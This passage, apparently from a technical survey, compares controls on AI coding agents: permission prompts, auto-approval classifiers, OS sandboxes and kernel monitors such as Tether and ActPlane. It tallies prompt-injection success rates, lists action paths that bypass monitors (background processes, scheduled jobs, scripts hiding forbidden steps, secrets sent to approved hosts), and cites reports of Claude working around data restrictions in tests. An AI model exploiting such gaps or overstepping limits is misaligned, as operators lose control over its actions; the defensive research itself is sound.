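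The experiment with paid testers, described earlier, is better evidence. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed the same.

A similar shift occurs when people review code submitted by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The size of the submissions didn't change, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Fatigue would explain these changes, but so would reviewers learning which agents deserve trust. Reviewing finished code also differs from answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

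Some permission prompts are hard to answer well even for someone paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's role in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't be used to measure how often prompts prevent it.

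Users also respond to frequent prompts by writing broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, often one that covered a whole interpreter such as Python and so allowed almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Interviewers and vendors can easily mistake broad rules and disabled prompts for trust.

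Users who turn on automatic approval don't necessarily supervise the agent less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong.

### What automatic approval changes

Automatic approval reduces how often an agent interrupts the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode in which a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In its illustration, based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer method in four of those seven cases and asks the user in three, whereas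 manual mode would have sent the user all 720 requests.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's request. It also rejected 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories. Including deletions and data tampering lowered that rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the extra misses weren't serious. They warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox.

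Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so auto mode's classifier may not account for the whole difference.

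In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks: only 0.09% succeeded with permission prompts and the classifier turned off. The test is more informative about Codex, whose reviewer reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

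Auto mode applies the user's rules before it consults the classifier, but it ignores allow rules that would let almost any code run. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session returns to asking the user for approval. The classifier also applies limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

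The office assistant's email rule would be awkward to implement in either system. Permission rules can block the mail tool or require approval for each use, but they can't make these restrictions depend on whether the agent has read a confidential file. Administrators can give Claude Code's classifier prohibitions that users can't waive. However, the classifier doesn't normally receive tool results, so the operator would also need a hook on the file tool to pass it the file's label.

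### The case for asking a person

Wang, Li and Tian argue that some decisions depend on information that only the user has. A request to "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files matter or what risks are acceptable, and a more capable model would still lack that information. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that checks it. A person can supply the missing information, and a written rule gives the same answer every time.

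The argument about missing information is strong, but it supports asking users good questions more than asking them to approve every command. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that people read plans and use their judgement.

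Permission prompts are therefore probably best used for rare decisions with large consequences, with a clear description of the action's effect and whether anyone could undo it. Wang, Li and Tian mention RTBAS, a research system that asks only about risky actions. It prevented every targeted attack in its tests and made the agent 2% less useful. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. A prompt also has to block the action until someone answers, and the tests of parallel workflows showed that this doesn't always happen.

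### Why equivalent settings differ and drift apart

A company that uses both coding agents might try to copy its rules from one to the other. Similar settings can have quite different effects:

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a command | Runs it without asking | Runs it without asking and outside the sandbox |
| Save an approval for a command | Applies in the same code repository | Applies to all the user's projects |
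| Never ask | `dontAsk` refuses actions that would need approval | `never` lets the agent do whatever the sandbox permits |
| Automatic review | Covers most shell commands | Covers only actions that would need approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
| Block reading `/clients/**` | In a user's settings, means a folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder | Means a folder at the top level of the disk |

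The difference in the last row is particularly easy to miss because the copied rule would protect the wrong folder without causing an error. Rules can also work differently within one vendor's products. Cowork, another Anthropic product, applies a Claude Code rule that denies the whole shell tool but not one that allows it. On Windows, Codex's administrator rule against reading a file covers its file tools but not programs started from the shell.

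Even settings that start out equivalent diverge over time. Each approval a user saves adds a rule on that person's machine. Wang, Li and Tian found few products that show how an agent's permissions have grown during a session. The share of Claude Code users with their own allow rules for shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Updates can also change a default, so two employees with identical settings files but different versions of Claude Code may start in different modes. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, warn more generally that an agent's permissions can be scattered across libraries, interfaces and configuration files. OpenAI advises administrators to compare users' settings with the managed policy from time to time.

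Product settings can check the tool calls that the product runs, usually including their arguments, but most rules apply to one call at a time and can't track what a program does after it starts. To use the same rule in another product, a team has to rewrite it and test its effect there. One team can manage each product's settings centrally, but it needs a separate administrator system for each vendor and a way to confirm that every machine has received the current policy.

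## Operating-system sandboxes and network limits

A permission rule applies before a command starts, but the program that the command launches may do much more than its name suggests. That program must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The kernel can therefore limit an agent's commands and everything they start, whatever framework or product the agent belongs to. A sandbox is a set of such limits.

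### Ways to confine an agent

Operators can choose from several mechanisms and often combine them:

| Mechanism | How it limits the agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent runs as its own user, with that user's file permissions | Everything the account may do, whatever the task |
| Container | The agent's processes get their own file system, process list and network, but share the host's kernel | Any use of the folders and connections inside the container |
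| Virtual machine | The agent gets a whole operating system with its own kernel | Any use of the folders and connections inside the machine |
| File restrictions | The kernel refuses reads or writes outside listed paths | Any use of the permitted files |
| Default-deny networking | The agent can reach only listed hosts | Any message to a listed host |
| System-call filter | The kernel refuses some kinds of request altogether | Any use of the other kinds |

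The simplest way to isolate an agent is to give it a separate user account. An agent that runs under an employee's account can open every file the employee can, including saved passwords, while a new account starts with far fewer rights. Containers start quickly, but they share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may expose the host. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the agent and the host, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

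None of these mechanisms checks whether an action suits the task. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) points out that a shell can run the wrong command inside a container as easily as outside it. If the office assistant's container holds the customer files and can connect to the mail provider, the assistant can send the forbidden email without breaking any limit.

### Default-deny networking

An ordinary computer lets a program connect to any host unless a rule forbids it. Default-deny networking reverses this, so the operator lists the few hosts a task needs instead of predicting every site that could cause trouble.

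Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data, with minimal real-world effect. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This rules out such actions in those evaluations without anyone having to foresee each one.

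To limit an agent to a few hosts, operators usually remove its direct route to the network and provide a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination. A program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect.

A list of permitted hosts doesn't limit what the agent does on those hosts. Many sites that coding agents need, such as code-hosting services, also accept uploads, so an agent could upload a confidential file to a site the operator has allowed.

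### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox restricts file access and blocks network connections unless they are allowed. On macOS it uses the built-in Seatbelt framework, and on Linux it uses a tool called bubblewrap. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even in those folders, it can't change the settings files that Claude Code loads, because it could then widen its own permissions. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold access keys, so users have to block access to those files separately.

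On Linux, each command runs in a private network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy checks host names against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. It doesn't decrypt traffic by default. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new host. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts along with the command, the classifier reviews both, and any approval applies only to that command.

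The proxy can also keep access keys away from the agent. A command gets a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to hosts the user has approved for that key. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The file tools follow permission rules instead, while local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program.

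An operator who needs the limits enforced should also change two of Claude Code's defaults. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose rerunning it outside, and an existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without a prompt. Administrators can turn off both behaviours and lock the list of hosts.

### What a system-call check receives

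Suppose the office assistant runs on a company server. When it reads the customer's account and sends the email, the kernel receives requests roughly like these:

```
open     /clients/4417/account.pdf    process 2210, account "assistant"
connect  203.0.113.25, port 443       process 2210, account "assistant"
```

The kernel can link each request to a process and to whatever started that process, so it can follow a script even when the script's steps don't appear in any tool call. But it doesn't receive the tool's name, so a read by the file tool looks the same as a read by a search program. The requests run under the assistant's account, which doesn't show which employee asked for the summary. The kernel also doesn't receive the purpose of a request, and it can't read the email's recipient because the connection is encrypted.

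The rules that people write for agents often leave out information needed to enforce them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 rules for coding agents from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 45% could be checked against operating-system events, such as a file deletion or a program start. Another 38% depended on what a file contained, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. Excluding that last group, only 26% of the rules named every file and command they applied to. To enforce a rule to run the tests before saving a change to the repository, for example, someone has to find out which command runs the tests.

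A blocked program usually gets a generic error such as "operation not permitted", so the agent has to guess which rule it broke and what it could do instead.

### Tether: try the command first, then decide

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, try to recover a command's meaning from its system calls. Their system handles each shell command in five steps:

1. **Run the command in a disposable copy of the file system.** The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary layer on top of them. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
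2. **Trace its system calls.** Tether records which files each process reads and writes, which processes it starts and what data passes between them.
3. **Infer what the command did.** Tether translates the trace into 11 kinds of action. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether infers a copy. If it reads a file and then sends a network request, Tether infers an upload. Output to the terminal counts as a read by the agent, because the harness adds it to the model's context.
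4. **Check the actions and update the labels.** The policy allows or denies each action, and every allowed action can change the sensitivity labels of files or of the agent's context.
5. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it throws them away. It checks each network request while the command is running, and then forwards or drops it.

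The labels form an order, such as Public < Sensitive. Tether keeps a label σ(f) for the content of each file f and a label T for the agent's context. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels, and in a simple order like this one it gives the higher of the two. The main updates are:

- The agent reads file f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- The agent writes to file f from its context: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
- A command copies file a to file b: σ(b) becomes σ(a) ⊔ the label of b's folder.

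The paper's example involves a company's server inventory, which is Sensitive, and a status report, which is Public. The agent may upload reports to the code-hosting service GitHub, but the inventory must not go there. A simplified rule would be:

```
rule public_uploads_only:
  on uploadNet(file, host)
  if σ[file, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

The sign ⊑ means "no more sensitive than". The agent then runs three commands:

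| Command | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that matches only a command's text would treat them alike. Tether denies the second because the label has moved with the data. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of temporary files. Tether would still allow the upload of a different report made from public files.

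The simplified rule doesn't account for what the agent has read. A fuller version in the paper also checks the context label T, so that the agent can't read the inventory and then type it into a request. None of the 11 actions lowers T, so after reading the inventory the agent can't upload even a public report to GitHub.

The office assistant would run into this restriction straight away, because it has to read the confidential file to summarise it. If its mail tool ran as a shell command, Tether could block the email that followed. But Tether's network rules specify hosts, not recipients, so the operator would have to block or permit the entire mail provider.

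When a process reads one file and writes another, Tether can't follow the data between them, so it treats the data as copied even if the two files are unrelated. This avoids missing real copies but causes some false alarms.

### Tether's results and what "in scope" excludes

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software work in environments with several connected services. In benign runs the agent did an ordinary task, and in adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful one. The rules were the same throughout, but labels and permitted hosts were set for each task. For comparison, the team tested an open-source version of Claude Code's auto-mode classifier with its default rules and with Tether's policy added.

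| Measure | Tether | Auto mode | Auto mode with Tether's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: adversarial runs blocked | 199 of 199 | 173 of 199 | 164 of 199 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena: adversarial runs blocked | 145 of 145 | 142 of 145 | 143 of 145 |
| LinuxArena: benign runs blocked | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

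Tether blocked every attack in these runs, but all of them were "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether could trace and interpret. The scope leaves out three groups of runs:

- **Work in background processes or databases.** Tether's tracing stops when the foreground command ends, and it can't follow data through a database query.
- **Attacks that depend on meaning.** An agent that inserts harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would need a model to judge the content.
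- **Runs the team couldn't replay,** for example because they needed an outside service that it couldn't simulate.

An operator could configure Tether to block all background processes and database access. In a separate test, this stricter policy intercepted a further 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. The policy would be hard to use with an agent whose job involves a database.

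Choosing runs that Tether can trace also biases the comparison with auto mode in Tether's favour. Even so, auto mode with Tether's policy did well on LinuxArena, missing two attacks and raising a third as many false alarms as Tether. Tether has a clearer advantage on MonitoringBenchHonest, and its results are more consistent. The auto-mode classifier sometimes gave a different result when rerun on the same run, and it didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

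Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often during a software installation. Seven were for connections to hosts that the task hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues defend both kinds of refusal and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. The other 17 are harder to avoid, because a search across the whole disk opens secret files along the way and Tether treats the agent as having read them.

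The false-positive rates may be higher on unfamiliar work, because the team used results from benchmark runs to revise the policy.

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The team proved seven properties of its 24-rule test policy, including that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs hold for action sequences of any length, but they cover only the actions that Tether infers. If the tracing misses a copy, the file keeps a label that is too low and the guarantee fails.

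The team found gaps of this kind by automatically generating thousands of file operations and by having Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the system. Over three versions, the model's success rate fell from 40% to zero. This is encouraging, but the test had only ten tasks and excluded out-of-scope actions.

Tether is still a prototype. Its tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and Tether decrypts web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests. To deploy Tether, a company would need a faster tracer, as well as a decrypting proxy to inspect requests to real sites.

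### ActPlane: checks inside the kernel

ActPlane, published in June 2026, also attaches labels to files, processes and network addresses, but it checks operations on the real file system as they happen. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. A rule can block an operation before it takes effect, kill the process just afterwards, or send the agent a reminder. One rule kills an attempt to save a change to the code repository unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

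This approach slows the agent much less than Tether's tracing does. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on a recorded agent task and at most 8.4% when building the Linux kernel, which starts many processes. But ActPlane has no disposable copy to discard, so any changes a command made before the forbidden operation remain.

ActPlane has an agent write the rules, since an agent working on a project can find out which command runs its tests. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 suitable rules from the 64 projects into ActPlane's language for about three cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms in the main test. During a session, the working agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those the operator loaded beforehand.

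ActPlane also returns the reason for a refusal to the agent. In 114 test runs that broke a rule, the agent corrected itself in 86 when it received the reason and in 27 when it received only a generic error, although both versions detected about three-quarters of the violations. Operators of ordinary sandboxes could probably get some of this benefit without changing the kernel checks, by having the harness explain refusals to the model.

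Operating-system controls can check what an agent's processes do with files, other programs and the network, even when those actions come from inside a script, but they don't have access to tool names, the user's request or activity on remote servers. An operator can reuse the limits for any agent on the same operating system after adjusting the paths, hosts and labels to the task. One team can oversee these limits if it manages the machines the agents run on, but it needs a separate service to distribute the rules and collect the records.

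## Which agent actions each kind of control checks

A control's own log can't show what the control missed, because it contains only the actions that reached it. Toyoda and colleagues' guardscope (November 2026) compares that log with the operating system kernel's independent record of what the agent's processes did, so it can test a vendor's claims about coverage.

### Checked, prevented and bypassed

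guardscope gives each action one of three main outcomes:

- Checked: the action passes an enforcement point, where the control evaluates it and allows or denies it.
- Prevented: something outside the policy stops the action, such as a network with no route to the outside.
- Bypassed: the action meets neither an enforcement point nor a barrier, and takes effect.

If the office assistant sends its email through the mail tool and a gateway approves the call, the email counts as checked, even though it breaks the operator's rule. If a script tries to contact the mail provider directly and the network has no route there, the email is prevented. If the network has a route and no control evaluates the connection, the email bypasses the controls.

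### Fifteen ways for an action to take effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect. They fall into six broad groups:

- Calls to tool servers: over HTTP, through a pipe to a program on the same machine, or through another local channel.
- Work in the agent's own process: a tool that only computes something in memory, or code that opens a file or connection directly.
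- Programs the agent starts: a subprocess that finishes before the tool call returns, a background process that keeps running, or a job for a scheduler or other system service.
- Connections outside tool calls: straight to an outside host, or through a local helper such as a database on the same machine.
- Indirect work: a tool that calls a tool server itself, or a sub-agent that takes over part of the task.
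- Exchanges other than tool calls: the harness acting directly on the text of a model's reply, a client's request for something other than a tool, or a request from a tool server back to the harness.

The team drew up the list by studying real harnesses and comparing proposals with two language models. The list is careful, but nobody has shown that it is complete.

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out whether a control in each position would check each path. The table shows how many paths each position checks. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the operator has connected the parts.

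| Group of paths | Plain HTTP tool gateway | Harness permissions | In-process policy engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tool servers (3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Work in the agent's own process (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Programs the agent starts (3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, and 1 depends |
| Connections outside tool calls (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect work (2) | 0, and 2 depend | 0, and 1 depends | 0, and 1 depends | 2 |
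| Exchanges other than tool calls (3) | 0, and 1 depends | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total (15) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

HTTP tool calls are the only path the gateway is certain to check. An operator can raise the number to three paths by also sending local tool calls through the gateway. Closing the network blocks direct connections without the gateway evaluating them.

Harness permissions and in-process policy engines both check the same five kinds of action: all three kinds of tool-server call, calls to tools that work in memory, and subprocesses. An in-process policy engine evaluates calls at the point where the harness passes them to tools.

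Controls in the kernel miss tools that work only in memory, because these tools make no request to the kernel. They may also miss scheduled jobs, because a separate service runs them later, outside the agent's family of processes. Tether, from Sistla and colleagues, also can't follow work in background services in detail.

### Five paths that only the kernel position can reach

According to Toyoda and colleagues, five paths bypass every position above the kernel:

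- direct file and network operations by the agent's own process
- connections through a local helper
- jobs for a scheduler or other system service
- background processes that outlive the tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

An operator who combines a gateway with harness permissions gets more detail about tool calls, but neither control checks any of these five actions. A control in the kernel can check four of them and sometimes the fifth, scheduled jobs.

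Combining controls can still help with other paths. A closed network prevents direct connections that harness permissions would miss. A gateway can also check a tool's own calls to a tool server if the operator routes them through it. Toyoda and colleagues mark those calls as "depends" for a gateway alone, but as unchecked for a gateway combined with harness permissions. The combined rating looks too strict, since adding harness permissions shouldn't stop the gateway from checking the calls.

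Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example of the path for direct operations, but Claude Code's permission rules do cover those tools. The path is easier to justify if "direct operations" means operations that a tool's code performs without a separate tool call for the harness to evaluate.

Most existing products are placed where they can check fewer of an agent's actions. Toyoda and colleagues surveyed deployed systems and found more gateways than any other kind of control. They found only one control, ActPlane, that enforces an agent policy in the kernel.

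### What happened in the tests

guardscope's test consists of 15 fixed actions. Seven are tool calls, made over HTTP or through a local pipe. The other eight write files, start processes, connect directly to the network or access credentials. The software replays these actions through a real harness without a live model, so every run is the same.

A control that is still starting up would appear to miss actions, so guardscope first issues an action that the policy must deny, and begins the test only after the control refuses it and records the refusal. A separate sensor, Tracee, records kernel events throughout, and guardscope then matches the control's decisions to those events. If the control reports a denial, guardscope checks that the action left no trace in the kernel record.

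Toyoda and colleagues ran every design with a harness called Pi. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was ActPlane.

| Control | Actions checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP tool gateway | HTTP tool calls only | 0 | All others |
| Gateway with a closed network | HTTP tool calls only | 2 | All others |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 7 | 2 | 6 |
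| Harness permissions | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| In-process policy engine | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Adding a gateway to harness permissions didn't change the number of actions checked, because the harness already checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect without a policy check. The gateway with a closed network left fewer actions unchecked, because the network stopped two of them.

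ActPlane also checked seven actions, none of which harness permissions had checked. It missed every tool call but checked the other eight actions, except for a direct network message of a kind that its hooks didn't cover. If combining the two controls doesn't change what each one checks, harness permissions and ActPlane together would check 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing controls at different layers, but they didn't test this pair together.

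The plain HTTP gateway gave the same results with a second harness, OpenClaw, and most of the designs gave identical counts on two types of processor. This suggests that the results depend more on where the control sits than on the harness or machine.

### How far the results go

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through a local pipe, direct network connections, and direct operations by the agent's own process. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including every "depends", come from analysis alone. The tests covered one of the five paths that bypass everything above the kernel.

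Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed their analysis for the kinds of action they tested, but the kernel result supports it only weakly. According to the analysis, a control in the kernel can check tool calls on both tested paths, but ActPlane checked none. They explain that the analysis describes the most a control in the kernel can check, while a real control checks only the channels its hooks reach, so an operator choosing a product needs to know what its hooks cover.

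AgentSentinel, another kernel-level monitor, had a similar gap in the tests reported in *AgentBouncer*. The monitor watches selected system events and ends a process if it classifies one of them as unsafe. Stopping an unrelated background process produced none of these events, and 16 of 20 attacks of that type succeeded.

Where a kernel control attaches also affects whether it can stop an action in time. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens through one kernel interface, but Zheng and colleagues explain that through the other, tracepoints, it can only observe the operation or kill the process afterwards. Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane with tracepoints, and had to keep to one kernel version because it failed to load on two others they tried. A company with many kinds of machine might therefore get different protection on each.

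A control can also check an action and make the wrong decision. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this with a small coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report. The results come from the saved files and the data that reached the receiving services, not from the controls' logs. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox blocked all uploads.

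Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved services on the agent's behalf. The reports arrived, but they contained secrets that an injected instruction had told the agent to include. The control had checked only the destination, not the content, yet guardscope would count those requests as checked. Singh and Srinivasa tested one small model on tasks they wrote themselves, so the results don't show how often this happens, but one case is enough to show that full coverage doesn't make a policy adequate.

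### Do harness permissions really check subprocesses?

In their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues say that harness permissions check subprocesses. In the tests, however, processes started without a check under harness permissions, with or without a gateway, and under the in-process engine.

Subprocesses are not among the four paths that the tests exercised, so the explanation seems to be that the team counted those process launches as direct operations by the agent's own process, which don't pass through the harness's usual route for tool calls. The subprocess path covers a different case, in which the agent requests a shell command and the harness evaluates the request before running it.

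This removes the contradiction, but it also means that no run tested the subprocess path. That is a large gap, because coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. The classification is also somewhat unclear, since the paper describes direct operations as file and network operations but calls the launch that ActPlane stopped a "subprocess spawn".

Even if the analysis is right, the harness checks only the request to start the program. Toyoda and colleagues treat that one decision as covering everything the subprocess does, as long as it finishes before the tool call returns.

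Other tests suggest that approving a program's launch is a poor substitute for checking what the program then does. Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three controls that evaluate tool calls on 114 recorded rule violations. ActPlane detected 77% of them, and the other controls detected 34% to 40%. All four did about equally well when a tool call performed the forbidden action directly. When the action happened inside a program whose command looked harmless, the tool-call controls got almost none of the cases right. Zheng and colleagues deliberately included such indirect actions in the benchmark, so the difference between direct and indirect actions is more useful than the overall percentages, which are a poor guide to everyday use.

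*AgentBouncer* reports a similar difference for tools that do their advertised job but also secretly do something harmful. AgentBouncer, which evaluates system calls, stopped 79 of 85 such attacks, while Drift, which compares tool calls with the agent's plan, stopped none.

A harness can refuse commands whose effects it can't predict, but this would block a lot of useful work. *LEANGUARD* describes a guard that does this. In tests, the guard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't predict their effects, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands.

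### Seeing more actions and understanding each one

The positions that cover more paths tend to receive less information about each action. Singh and Srinivasa compare what a check on the tool call and a sandbox can each use:

| Action | Available to a check on the tool call | Available to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the request | The location that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the request | Whether that location permits writing |
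| Send data to a service | The service's name and the data | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The folders and network it can reach |

A sandbox sometimes has better information than a check on the tool call. A path in a tool call may lead to a different file from the one its name suggests, but the operating system resolves the path before opening the file, so the sandbox can check the actual file. For network traffic, however, the destination alone gives much less information than the message itself.

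Toyoda and colleagues treat coverage, detail and noise as separate properties because kernel records also include other programs' activity. Harness permissions cover five paths, but they can use the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the session. The in-process engine covers the same five paths in less detail because, in this design, it receives argument values without the tool's name or the session context.

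*AgentBouncer* measures the effect of the missing information. On an average software task, the system made 28,167 decisions about system calls. One version refused everything that its 60 preset rules didn't allow. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 73% with the full system. The rules couldn't distinguish an edit the task needed from any other change to a file.

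The full system sends uncertain cases to a language model, along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. About 11% of the attacks succeeded against this version. The system needed the model for only about eight decisions per task, because preset rules and stored decisions handled the rest. Sending every decision to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task. With the rules and stored decisions, the system added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

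More detail about the action itself also helped. AgentBouncer sends web traffic through a decrypting proxy that supplies the full web address and the content, which AgentSentinel lacks. AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in two. Missing content was also a problem for AgentBouncer. For file changes, it receives the file's name but not the new text, and 5 of 20 attacks that altered a start-up file succeeded.

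Security researchers call this mismatch between low-level events and their meaning the semantic gap. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the classic version, in which a monitor outside a virtual machine has to interpret raw memory as files and processes.

One way to narrow the gap is to collect both kinds of record and match them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures the agent's exchanges with its model and the kernel events that follow. It links the two using three clues: which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether a file name or web address appears in both. In one test, it reduced 521 events to 37, and a language model then detected that the agent had followed an injected instruction. The monitoring slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. AgentSight helps investigators reconstruct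 what happened, but it doesn't block actions. Links based on timing could also be wrong when several agents work at once.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes using the two positions in sequence. A check with access to the tool call and its context first sets a list of system calls the tool may make. The kernel then enforces that list on the tool and every process it starts. A harmful tool couldn't make any other system calls, but it could misuse the permitted ones. The list for the office assistant's mail tool would have to allow a connection to the mail provider, so the check on the tool call would still have to catch the email to the outside accountant.

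## Rules that depend on earlier actions

A control can check every action and still allow a forbidden sequence if its rules can't refer to what the agent has already done. The office assistant, for example, is allowed to read a confidential file and to email an outside address, but not to send that email after reading the file.

### What a permission list can't express

A permission list names the actions that each agent may take. Suppose the assistant works on two tasks:

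| Earlier step | Proposed action | What the operator wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public price list | Emails the accountant | Allow |
| Reads a confidential account | Emails the accountant | Deny |

The list checks only the agent's identity and the kind of action, which are the same for both emails, so it must allow both or block both. Allowing email would let the assistant send out the confidential account, while blocking it would also stop the assistant from sending the price list. Checking the recipient as well wouldn't help, because both emails go to the same address.

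### Rules as functions of the execution path

Kaptein and colleagues propose a model in which each rule has four inputs:

- **A**, the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner
- **P**, the execution path so far, in which each step has a type, an input and an output
- **s\***, the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet
- **Σ**, the shared state, which holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data

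Rule j returns πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ), a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the action would violate the rule. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. A language model acting as a judge doesn't meet this requirement, so its verdict counts as another step in the path, which a rule can then use.

A permission list is a special case that ignores the path, the action's input and the shared state:

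π = 0 if the action's type is on the agent's list, and 1 otherwise.

The full model can also express rules about order, such as requiring a person's approval before any external action. The system can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far and the number of steps taken, and update it after each step instead of rereading the whole path.

To combine the rules, the system calculates the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

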